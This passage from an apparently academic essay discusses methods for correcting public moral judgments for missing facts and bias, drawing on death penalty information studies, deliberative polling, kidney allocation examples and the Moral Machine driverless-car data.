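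Barak-Corren and colleagues found that this distinction lost support when people considered both cases at once. They allow for two explanations: people may have found the distinction unjustified on reflection, or they may have dropped it because it is hard to articulate. Earlier research suggests that few people can put the distinction into words, even when their verdicts follow it. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are much easier to state. Joint evaluation may therefore favor principles that people can express quickly, which is no reason to think those principles are better.

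The same difficulty would arise in allocating kidneys. Suppose the hospital shows a respondent two pairs of patients that are identical except that the patient who has waited longer is 40 in the first pair and 70 in the second. If the respondent favors that patient only in the first pair, a researcher who thinks age is irrelevant will see an inconsistency, while a respondent who thinks young people should come first will see two different cases. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, both opinions about age had supporters.

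The natural solution is to let respondents decide whether a difference between the cases justifies their two answers. The hospital could show them both answers and ask. It would let those who said no answer again, and record the reasons of those who said yes. This follows Campbell and Kumar's account more closely than most of the experiments do, because it includes the search for a relevant difference. It would also help interpret the 30% of conflicts that people left unchanged in *Fallible but improvable*, since some of those people may have had a reason to keep both verdicts.

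Some respondents invent a reason to avoid changing an answer. McHugh and colleagues propose a stricter standard for deciding whether a verdict rests on a reason. The person should mention the reason without prompting, endorse it when asked, and apply it consistently in other situations. When they tested whether people condemned sibling incest because of possible harm, few participants met all three conditions.

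The third condition is the most useful here. A respondent might say that a patient's past drinking matters because heavy drinkers will damage the new kidney. The hospital could then describe a patient who hasn't drunk for ten years and whose doctors see no added risk. If the respondent still rejects that patient because of the drinking, the risk to the kidney was not the real reason, or not the only one. Putting bystanders around Singer's pond works the same way. The first condition is too strict for a survey, because it would count against anyone who follows a defensible principle but can't state it.

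Respondents also need permission to leave a conflict unresolved. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* gives the example of Carol, who thinks a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When asked about an upper-class banker who steals $10 million, she is inclined to say ten years, but she remembers her first answer and says life. The post calls this false consistency if she changed her answer only to match the first one, without examining why her intuitions conflicted. The five-year sentence may have been too harsh, or the amount stolen may matter less than she assumed. A survey that accepted only consistent answers would record the life sentence as her considered judgment.

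## Evidence on correcting for missing facts and for bias

A respondent can give consistent answers that all rest on the same factual mistake or prejudice. To correct for ignorance, researchers have to find out what people would say if they knew the relevant facts. The best-studied attempt to do this began with a judge's claim about the death penalty.

### Justice Marshall's informed citizen

In *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment. The Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and most courts had applied this ban by asking whether a punishment shocks the conscience of the people. Marshall (1972) agreed with the result but gave opinion polls little weight, because he thought Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He asked instead whether they would still accept it if they were "fully informed" about its aims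 and drawbacks.

He thought they would, and he listed the facts he expected to persuade them. Executing someone costs more than imprisoning them for life and deters murder no better, and convicted murderers usually behave well in prison and after release. If people still hesitated, he would add that the death penalty falls mostly on the poor and on minorities, and that it has killed some innocent people.

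Marshall saw that someone could accept all this and still think that murderers deserve to die. He answered that the Constitution does not let a legislature punish for retribution alone, and that Americans would never knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". Here Marshall was setting aside a moral view rather than correcting for ignorance, since a person who thinks murderers deserve death may not be missing any fact.

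States then passed new death penalty laws, which looked like good evidence of what the public wanted. Marshall replied in *Gregg v Georgia* (1976) that the laws were not conclusive because what mattered was the opinion of an informed citizenry, and by then he had a study to cite.

### Tests with essays and courses

In *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, Sarat and Vidmar (1976) gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. The first covered the weak evidence that the death penalty deters crime. The second covered discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. The third combined the first two, and the fourth was a control essay on a different subject. Participants gave their opinions on the death penalty before and after reading.

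Reviewers disagree about the result. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, call the drop in support substantial but note that the essays did not lead a majority to oppose the death penalty. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, says most of the reductions were not statistically significant. On either reading, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg overstate the result when they cite the study as confirming Marshall's hypothesis.

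Reading a short essay for an hour can't fully inform anyone, so some later researchers taught people much more. Neil Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer added library reading and group discussion. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, used a whole college course. Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, returned to short essays to compare two kinds of fact, and Cox compared five kinds.

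| Study | Participants | Information | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer | 39 students in Canada | Long essay, library reading and discussion | Support fell from about half to 24% |
| Bohm, Clark and Aveni | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of whom took the course | 40-hour course | Support fell modestly, and most still approved |
| Lambert and Clarke | 730 students in Michigan | Essay on deterrence or on innocent people sentenced to death | Support fell slightly after the essay on innocence only |
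| Cox | 362 students in the northeastern US | Short text on one of five topics, or on all five | Opinion shifted after the texts on cost and on discrimination against the poor, but not after the others |

The most dramatic result comes from the smallest study. The courses have other weaknesses. Students chose to take them, and Cox points out that the instructor in several of them announced at the start that he opposed the death penalty, so some students may have agreed with him in the hope of a better grade.

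*More than ten years after* (Bohm and Vogel, 2004) found that support for the death penalty fell after a class on the subject, returned to its starting level within two or three years, and was slightly higher still after more than ten. Only 69 of the original 120 students took part in the last survey. If students returned to their old opinions because they had forgotten the facts, Marshall could still be right about informed people. If they had been echoing their instructor, the opinions they gave at the end of the course were never their own. A quiz at each follow-up would have helped, because forgetting could not explain why students who remembered the facts went back to their old opinions. Forgetting would matter little for the hospital, because respondents need to know what remission means only while they are choosing.

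Information can also polarize people. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Each side ended up more convinced of its original view. If this were typical, informing the public would drive people further apart instead of leading them to a shared considered judgment. But Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later looked for this kind of backlash in three survey experiments and found none, so it is probably uncommon.

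It is also unclear which facts matter. Learning about innocent people on death row changed opinions in Lambert and Clarke's study but not in Cox's, where students' opinions did not change significantly even after they read about all five topics. The differences between Cox's groups could easily be due to chance. Short texts probably change opinions about the death penalty very little.

One reason is that many people's opinions do not depend on the facts they cite. In a survey of 500 Californians that Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross published in 1983, most people said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Learning that executions don't deter murder should change the mind of someone who supports them only as a deterrent, but it gives no reason to change to someone who thinks murderers deserve death. People with strongly retributive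 views barely changed their minds in the studies by Sarat and Vidmar and by Bohm, Clark and Aveni, though Cox found no such pattern. Clarke and colleagues argue that facts about the execution of innocent people should sway even people with retributive views, because the belief that the guilty deserve death is no reason to execute the innocent.

Nearly all the facts on Marshall's list also count against the death penalty. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, therefore tested how slanted information affects both supporters and opponents, without assuming there is one objective set of facts to teach. The hospital could make Marshall's mistake without noticing if it explained remission, which helps Patient A, but left people with an exaggerated idea of how much longer A would live. It would then be correcting only the errors that favor B.

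### Predicting what informed people would say

Nobody can send the whole public on a course, so some political scientists estimate informed opinion from an ordinary survey. Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus applied the idea to opinions about policy in a 2003 book. For the hospital, the method would work like this:

1. Give every respondent a quiz about kidney disease and transplants, scored from 0 to 1.
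2. Fit a model that predicts each person's choice from their quiz score, their demographic group, and the interaction between the two. The interaction lets knowledge have a different effect in each group.
3. Set everyone's quiz score to 1, leave their other characteristics as they are, and average the predictions.

Suppose half of the respondents are under 50, and the fitted model is

$$P(\text{choose } A) = 0.32 + 0.30k + 0.17g - 0.25kg,$$

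where $k$ is the quiz score and $g$ is 1 for people aged 50 or over and 0 for everyone else.

| | Average quiz score | Chose A | Predicted with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.4 | 44% | 62% |
| 50 or over | 0.6 | 52% | 54% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 48% | 58% |

A loses the actual vote but wins the simulated one. Almost all of the change comes from younger respondents, who knew less and whose choices depended more on what they knew. Keeping only high scorers would be cruder, because it would leave mostly older respondents.

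Bartels used this kind of model to test the common assumption that uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out in a large electorate. He estimated that in six elections, incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Althaus also found that simulated opinion could differ from what polls recorded; on abortion, for example, simulated opinion was more liberal.

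The model treats the difference between informed and uninformed people as the effect of information, but the two groups may differ in other ways. People who know a lot about dialysis may have watched a relative go through it, and that experience could be why they favor the patient who has waited longest. Explaining dialysis to everyone else would not give them that experience. Researchers can control for more characteristics, but only ones they measured. If few people under 50 had a perfect score, the 62% would also be an extrapolation from a handful of unusual respondents.

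The "informed public" also depends on which quiz researchers choose. A quiz about life on dialysis would probably pick out people who sympathize with A, while a quiz about survival after transplants might pick out people who care about years gained and favor B. Instead of a quiz, Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how well informed each person was, which may partly reflect how confidently people talk. Assigning explanations at random, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose, deals with unmeasured differences between people, but someone still has to decide what the explanation says.

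### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, a way to survey people before and after informing them about an issue. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives briefing materials reviewed by people on different sides of the issue. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups with trained moderators and questioning experts who disagree with each other. Afterward, they answer the questionnaire again.

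Fishkin and his colleagues held the first deliberative poll in Manchester, England, in 1994, where about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

This avoids the main weakness of the simulation, because the same people answer before and after learning the facts. One-sided information is also less of a problem than in the death penalty courses, since participants hear from competing experts and no instructor grades them. But they learn, argue and meet strangers all in the same weekend, so their opinions may change because of the other participants as much as because of the facts. People willing to give up a weekend may also be unusual. The hospital could separate the effect of the facts from that of the discussions by giving some randomly chosen respondents only the briefing materials and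 inviting others to the discussions as well.

A deliberative poll also costs far more than a survey and covers only a few questions, while a model of kidney choices needs thousands of answers. A sensible compromise would be to hold a deliberative poll on a few difficult cases and check whether the statistical predictions match participants' answers after deliberating. If they don't match, the hospital should trust those answers over the predictions.

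### Hiding the feature that triggers a bias

The simplest way to keep a prejudice out of moral data is never to show respondents the feature that provokes it. Freedman and colleagues did this in their kidney study. Two researchers independently sorted the features that participants named into categories, and the team kept the three that participants most often approved of: age, health-related behavior and general health. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example.

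Most participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for choosing between patients, so the people who then made those choices were not told the patients' race. They picked the most popular profile in 94% of its comparisons and the least popular in 6%. When Freedman and colleagues used these preferences to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, the ranking of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights. Nearly all of the effect was on patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types.

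Freedman and colleagues say that the algorithm might have learned to use race if they had shown it, but that leaving it out still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias". Prejudice can return through a proxy, a feature that correlates with the omitted one.

Suppose prejudiced respondents would be 20 percentage points less likely to choose a patient if they knew that the patient belonged to a religious minority. The hospital hides each patient's religion but shows which part of the city they live in. Of the 500 patients in the north, 400 belong to the minority, compared with 100 of the 500 in the south. Respondents who know these numbers and use them to guess religion will mark down every northern patient by 16 points and every southern patient by 4. Minority patients then lose 13.6 points on average and the others lose 6.4. Hiding religion has reduced the gap from 20 points to 7.2,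 but it has also created a new injustice, because the 100 northerners outside the minority now lose 16 points to prejudice against a group they don't belong to.

A proxy can disadvantage a group even if no respondent is prejudiced. Skin cancer, which Freedman and colleagues used as their example of poor general health, is much more common among white Americans than black Americans, so a weight against it would slightly disadvantage white patients as a group. Blood type frequencies also differ between racial groups, so the tie-breaking rules would affect some groups more than others.

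The hospital can easily stop showing where patients live, since it has no bearing on who should get a kidney. Years of life gained is harder to drop. If minority patients gain fewer years because they have had worse health care, a respondent who wants the kidney to do the most good will choose them less often. Adjusting the model until both groups have equal chances would override that respondent's reason, but leaving it alone would let past unfairness reduce a patient's chance of a transplant. Measuring the gap between the groups isn't enough to justify either choice without a moral argument.

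### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare hiding features to the veil of ignorance, Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. But Rawls's veil counters self-interest by keeping people ignorant about themselves, whereas hiding a patient's religion withholds information about someone else.

In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published seven experiments on the veil of ignorance, with 6,261 participants in total. For the footbridge case, some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and said what they would want to happen. When they then judged the ordinary version, more of them approved of pushing the man than in a group that had skipped the exercise, although most still did not. The exercise also made people more likely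 to favor the greater good in a medical dilemma, a question about driverless cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations, such as the effect of taking another person's perspective.

The exercise might have made people more impartial, but it also gives them an argument for pushing the man. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if he isn't, so anyone who wants to live will choose the push. The economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning to defend a form of utilitarianism, arguing that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average well-being. Rawls's veil hides the same information, but he would not let people behind it rely on such probabilities, and he concluded that they would protect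 whoever ends up worst off.

The same thing would happen with the kidney. A respondent with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 6 more years of life if the rule favors A (half of 12) and 8 if it favors B (half of 16), so this version of the veil favors B. The six years A has already waited do not count. A respondent who most wanted to avoid the worst outcome might choose A, since getting nothing after waiting six years seems worse than doing so after two.

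The veil can remove bias when respondents have a stake, for example when they are choosing rules for a car they will ride in. Members of the public choosing between two strangers and people judging the footbridge case have no obvious self-interest to remove. If the veil changes their verdicts, this is probably because it leads them to think about fairness in a particular way. That may be a good way to think, but the hospital should not treat it as a neutral way to correct for bias. It should present the veil to respondents as an argument and record their choices before and after.

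### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from inaction. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ethical Decision Head* that this bias passed from human raters to a driving model. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Raters compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it, along with a fixed safety score, to train the driving model.

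They then compared the driving model's choices with a utilitarian rulebook, which always required the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The model followed the rulebook in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers trained it without the raters' feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering the harm towards someone else, and that the model learned this preference.

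The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only two people rated the model's actions, both from a college population, and the paper gives no figures for how often they preferred inaction. The model trained on their feedback swerved right but never left, although left was correct in half of the scenarios. A preference for inaction should discourage swerving in either direction. Mbrice and colleagues also say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings, which could explain the result without any moral preference. The experiment does show that a small amount of human feedback can make a model deviate far from the rule its designers intended.

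Even if the raters did prefer inaction, they may not have been biased. Mbrice and colleagues also wrote a second rulebook, based loosely on Kant, in which the correct action was always to stay on course. The preference that counts as an error under the first rulebook would be perfect judgment under this one. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and would still believe it after learning the facts and thinking it over.

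A better test is whether the person's reason for the preference applies to the case. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that some people were reluctant to vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. This reluctance looks like a bias, because the same child faces both risks and most parents would presumably choose the smaller one once they compared them. A car that swerves, however, may kill a pedestrian who was in no danger. That pedestrian has a complaint that the child does not, since the child was already at risk from the disease. Someone who refuses to swerve for this reason is expressing a moral view, and a designer who corrects it as a bias is siding with utilitarians in a long-standing moral dispute.

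The hospital could look for the same tendency by preselecting a random patient on the form. If respondents tend to keep whichever patient was preselected, that is a bias, because hardly anyone thinks a ticked box gives a patient a claim to a kidney. But if they stay with A because A is at the head of the waiting list, they may believe that letting someone else jump the queue is unfair, so the hospital should ask them before it corrects anything.

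## The Moral Machine data and what correction does to them

Researchers have tried several ways of correcting the raw judgments that visitors to the Moral Machine website made about driverless cars. The corrected results all imply that gender should not affect who dies, but they differ on age.

### What visitors chose between

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reported on 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, but they could not answer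 that the difference between the groups should not matter.

A session had 13 cases. Twelve compared two groups on gender, age, fitness, social status, number, or species (humans or pets), with two cases for each feature. The thirteenth was entirely random. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This design let the team study nine features at once, with about 26 million possible cases. But almost nobody saw the same case twice, so the data cannot show how stable anyone's answers were.

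### What the averages mean

The team summarized each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one of its features changes, averaged over all values of the other features. As an invented example, suppose every case sets children against elderly people, with one group crossing legally and the other illegally. Visitors spare the children 90% of the time when the children are crossing legally and 60% of the time when they are crossing illegally.

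| Chance of being spared | Crossing legally | Crossing illegally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Elderly people | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | |

The AMCE of being young is 75% minus 25%, or 0.50. The AMCE of crossing legally is 65% minus 35%, or 0.30. Because the software assigns the features at random, children are no more likely than elderly people to be crossing legally, so legality cannot explain the 0.50.

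*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the actual average marginal component effects (AMCEs) from the Moral Machine. In every dilemma one group lives and the other dies, so readers can also use each AMCE to estimate how often visitors spared the favored side.

| Preference | AMCE | Favored side spared |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
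| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| High over low status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

To measure "high over low status" more cleanly, Awad and colleagues used only the cases that compared executives with homeless people.

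An AMCE does not show how many people hold a preference, so populations that would want cars to behave very differently can have nearly the same AMCE. The 0.49 for age could come from a population in which everyone leans towards the young, or from one in which half the people always spare the young and the other half ignore age, since the average of 1 and 0 is 0.50.

The size of the effects also depends on which cases the researchers include. Late in the project, the team added cases with similar people on both sides, such as children against children. They left these out of the main results and note that giving them equal weight would have halved the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. Visitors' values would have been the same, but a child facing another child has an even chance of being spared whatever the visitor prefers, which pulls the average down.

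### Who answered, and which answers the team removed

About 70% of the participants were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To test whether this skew affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. The order and direction of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak one about pedestrians and passengers. They acknowledge that reweighting helps only if the women who visited the site resemble the women who did not.

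They also had to decide how much each country should count. They could accept whatever mix of countries the respondents came from, give every country equal weight, or weight countries by population. They consider each option defensible and open to criticism, and they chose to accept the existing mix. This choice could affect how strong some preferences appear. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and stronger in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

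The team deleted only the 33,838 answers that took longer than 30 minutes, less than 0.1% of the total, and they list no attention check among their exclusions. Because the software randomized which outcome appeared on the left, random clicks would only shrink the AMCEs. If 20% of the answers were random, the reported AMCE of 0.49 for age would be 0.49/0.8, or 0.61, among attentive visitors.

Visitors who opened the written description of a case showed stronger preferences, perhaps because they were more attentive or understood the pictures better. Either way, the averages probably understate how strong a careful visitor's preferences would be in this format.

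### What the team claimed for policy

Awad and colleagues called the three strongest preferences (sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young) possible "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics. They did not ask governments to adopt these preferences, and they warned against treating a self-selected sample as conclusive evidence of what society wants. They argued that people who dislike a car's ethical rules may refuse to buy it or to tolerate it on the road.

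Awad and colleagues compared the results with rules that a German government ethics commission had proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as visitors did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited "any distinction based on personal features", including age, which conflicts with visitors' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues accept that a government might still follow the German rule, but they think it would have to explain why and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

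People in more economically unequal countries favored executives over homeless people more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may have shaped their moral preferences, which gives some reason to discount the preference for executives. But they also found that people in collectivistic cultures, which emphasize respect for older people, favored the young less. Culture could explain both preferences, so a cultural explanation cannot by itself show which one is a bias.

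### Letting people choose equal treatment

The apparent conflict with the German rule may come from the website's format. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the site found preferences for unequal treatment because it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They imagine a version that makes visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. Its averages might well show a racial bias, but this would not mean people want cars to decide by race.

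In their first study, they asked American and British participants one question about each feature. For gender, they asked whether engineers should program cars to kill men and save women, or the reverse. A randomly chosen half had only those two options, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match those of the Moral Machine. Both favor sparing women, but visitors to the Moral Machine site did so in only about 56% of the gender cases. The difference makes sense, because when two people differ only in gender, even a very slight preference decides the answer. On the website, the traffic signals and the car's course could also affect the choice. The 87.7% is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people felt, and it is less surprising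 that nearly everyone gave up the preference when they could.

The second study reworded the "treat equally" option because it had not mentioned killing, and some people might have thought it saved everyone. In the new version, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Among 843 Americans, 92.6% chose this option for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

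In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status, and 89.9% of participants rejected it. But they had to accept or reject those three features together, so the result doesn't show that they objected to each one. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but strongly objected to sparing executives would have had to reject the second car too.

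### An attention check that depends on the answer

Bigman and Gray's first study also shows how an exclusion rule can favor one verdict. They removed 647 of 2,999 people with usable responses, about 22%, for failing at least one of three attention checks. They had registered these rules in advance, so they couldn't choose exclusions to suit the result. Two of the checks had nothing to do with morality. One asked what day yesterday was and what the participant had eaten for breakfast, and the other gave instructions for setting three sliders.

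For the remaining check, participants had to say whether the questions had been about a driverless car or a human driver, and whether equal treatment had been an option. Their chance of passing depended partly on their verdict, because anyone who had just chosen equal treatment had an obvious reason to remember it. Someone who chose "save children" without reading further could easily fail, as could someone who read every option but had no interest in equality and forgot about it.

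Even in the worst case, the exclusions do not explain the majorities for equality. After the exclusions, 1,223 people remained in the group that could choose equality. Suppose that all 647 excluded people had belonged to this group and that none of them wanted equality. The share choosing equal treatment would fall from 97.9% to 64% for gender and from 77.3% to just under 51% for age. Both are still majorities, and the true bias must be far smaller because people in the other group failed checks too.

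### The reply and the sliders

The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues 2020, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*). They object that the third option is more attractive because, unlike the first two, it doesn't use the word "kill". They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe it just as accurately. They also point out that the more neutral wording in the second study reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

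Participants in the second study came from a different source, Mechanical Turk, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain it, because a random clicker would choose to save the elderly a third of the time, and almost nobody in the second study did.

In its reply, the team also argues that visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided each case on other grounds. If millions had done so, the team says, the preference for the young would have disappeared. That would be true if nearly everyone had ignored age. But if half of the visitors had ignored it and the rest had always spared the young, the AMCE would have been 0.50, almost exactly the value the team found.

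Their best evidence comes from a part of the website they had not analyzed in 2018. After 13 cases, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to say both should count equally. The team analyzed the answers of 585,531 people.

For sparing humans over pets, more lives, the young and people crossing legally, the most common slider position was away from the middle, and the answers leaned clearly the same way as the original choices. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, the most common position was the middle. Awad and colleagues say this confirms that those preferences are weak, but it is also consistent with Bigman and Gray's view that most people don't want gender or fitness to count. They report a clear gap only for status, where visitors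 had favored executives over homeless people in their choices but mostly asked for equal treatment on the slider. The team concludes that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on this bias.

### Why the starting position matters

The website started each slider at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Suppose the age slider runs from 0 (spare the elderly) to 100 (spare the young), and a visitor who spared the young in both age cases finds it at 90. If they think age should count for much less, they may drag it to 65 and stop, although they would have chosen 50 on a blank scale. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may also not want to contradict choices they have just made.

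The team tried to address this by repeating the analysis using only the sliders that people had moved. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one, but the number who moved any particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. The team calls this a stronger test because it counts only people who actively expressed a preference. However, a visitor who wanted equality and whose slider already stood in the middle had no reason to move it. The stricter analysis excludes such visitors, so it may undercount support for equality for some features.

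The slider's starting position may have had only a small effect, since visitors still rejected the preference for high status, which had the same AMCE as the preference for people crossing legally. A fairer test would start every slider at a random position and check whether people's final answers depended on it.

### Where the corrections disagree

Each method is meant to show what people think when they can reject a distinction. The table combines the website's results with figures that Paulo and colleagues take from Bigman and Gray's supplementary tables.

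| | Women over men | Young over old | More over fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored side spared on the website | 56% | 75% | 76% |
| Chose the favored side when forced to | 87.7% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Chose "treat equally" | 97.9% | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Chose equality in the second wording | 92.6% | 61.1% | 17.9% |
| Most common slider position | Equal | Favors the young | Favors more lives |

Every correction removes the preference for women but keeps the preference for saving more people. The results for age are opposite. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age, in both wordings, but most people who used the sliders still favored the young.

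Some of this disagreement may come from the samples, since slider users were volunteers from around the world who had just judged 13 crashes. The formats also differ. A slider lets people give age a little weight, whereas Bigman and Gray's question makes them choose between ignoring age and always sparing one group. Someone who wants a car to spare a child over a 90-year-old, but not a 30-year-old over a 40-year-old, could reasonably choose equality on Bigman and Gray's question and favor the young on the slider.

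Awad and colleagues suggest that people's preferences on these questions may be fragmented and inconsistent, in which case neither method records a settled opinion. The existing data can't show whether this is true, because no study has given the same people both formats. Until one does, designers could cite the sliders to justify cars that spare children, or Bigman and Gray to justify cars that ignore age, and claim in either case to have corrected the raw data.

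### What people mean by equal treatment

The word "equally" is ambiguous too. A car that treats a man and a woman equally might choose between them at random, or it might ignore their gender and stay on course. Random choice gives them the same chance of surviving, while staying on course is impartial but kills whoever is in the way.

The difference is clearest when the groups differ in size. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of participants wanted cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally. A car that did this by tossing a coin would kill the larger group half the time, yet only 0.3% of participants chose to save fewer people. In a study of intensive care decisions described by Savulescu and colleagues, participants could toss a coin between saving one life and saving five, and only 2 of 109 chose to do so. Many of the 39.7% probably meant that every life has equal value, which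 is compatible with saving as many as possible.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman distinguish impartiality, which they define as ignoring personal characteristics, from the rule a car follows to decide. They point out that impartiality only excludes certain grounds for a decision, so engineers must add a rule for what the car should do, such as choosing at random, alternating or staying on course. In a survey about age, gender and status, they offered participants each of these rules as a third option. They report that people mainly wanted impartiality, and that staying on course was the most attractive rule to go with it.

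That rule also has limits. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save one of them by swerving left or the other by swerving right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules in such a case, so that the car first avoids unnecessary deaths and then chooses at random. Similarly, a hospital that offered respondents the option "treat both patients equally" would need to say whether that meant holding a lottery, or ignoring religion and giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer.

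### From the data to a policy

Savulescu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to demonstrate Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, their procedure for screening public preferences and then testing them against moral theories. They judged the data robust enough to use.

They admitted that the self-selected sample raised serious concerns, but thought its size helped, because it included many thousands of people from every group and none of the six characteristics in the team's survey reversed any preference. This shows that young men did not create the preferences on their own, but it is weaker evidence of how strong the preferences are. Savulescu and colleagues repeat the original article's figure that men were 0.06% less inclined than women to spare female characters, which is probably a slip for 6 percentage points. Even with nearly 493,000 people surveyed and about a million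 gender cases, a gap of 0.06 points would be too small to tell apart from chance. A gap of 6 points would mean, for example, that men spared female characters in about 54% of cases and women did so in about 60%.

Their second reason was that people who relied on pictures and people who relied on text gave the same answers, which suggested that framing did not matter much. In fact, everyone saw the pictures, and those who also opened the text had stronger preferences in the same direction. Their third reason was that some of the preferences match how people and institutions behave. For instance, most people act as if saving more lives is better, and health systems often consider age when they allocate organs.

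They then compared four preferences with Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist theories. The fourth, a preference for saving people without disabilities, came from other research because the Moral Machine had not covered disability.

| Preference | What the theories imply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | All three reject it | Dropped |
| More people over fewer | Utilitarianism and contractualism support it, and a strict Kantian view opposes it | Kept |
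| Young over old | Utilitarianism and contractualism may support it | Perhaps kept for large differences in age |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Undecided |

They limit the preference about age because of the intensive care study. Participants in that study saved the infant who would live longer when the two differed greatly in life expectancy, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years versus 41.

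Bigman and Gray had published their results a year earlier, but Savulescu and colleagues do not discuss the forced choice in the main text of their article. They should have, because they say that preferences must survive irrelevant changes in wording or presentation before being tested against theories. Adding an option is a bigger change than rewording one, since it lets people give an answer they could not give before. But for that reason, a preference that most people drop when the option appears is a poor candidate for their considered judgment.

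The forced-choice finding undermines only part of the application. The preference for saving more people remains, especially in the clearer wording, where 81.6% chose it. The preference for saving women is still rejected, but for a better reason, since moral theory doesn't have to overrule the public if almost everyone disowns the preference when asked. The result for age could change. The panel would find a strong public preference that two theories support if it used the website's figures, but Bigman and Gray's figures would show that most people want cars to ignore age, as the German commission does. The two supporting theories are also less independent than they seem, since the veil of ignorance tends to lead people to utilitarian choices.

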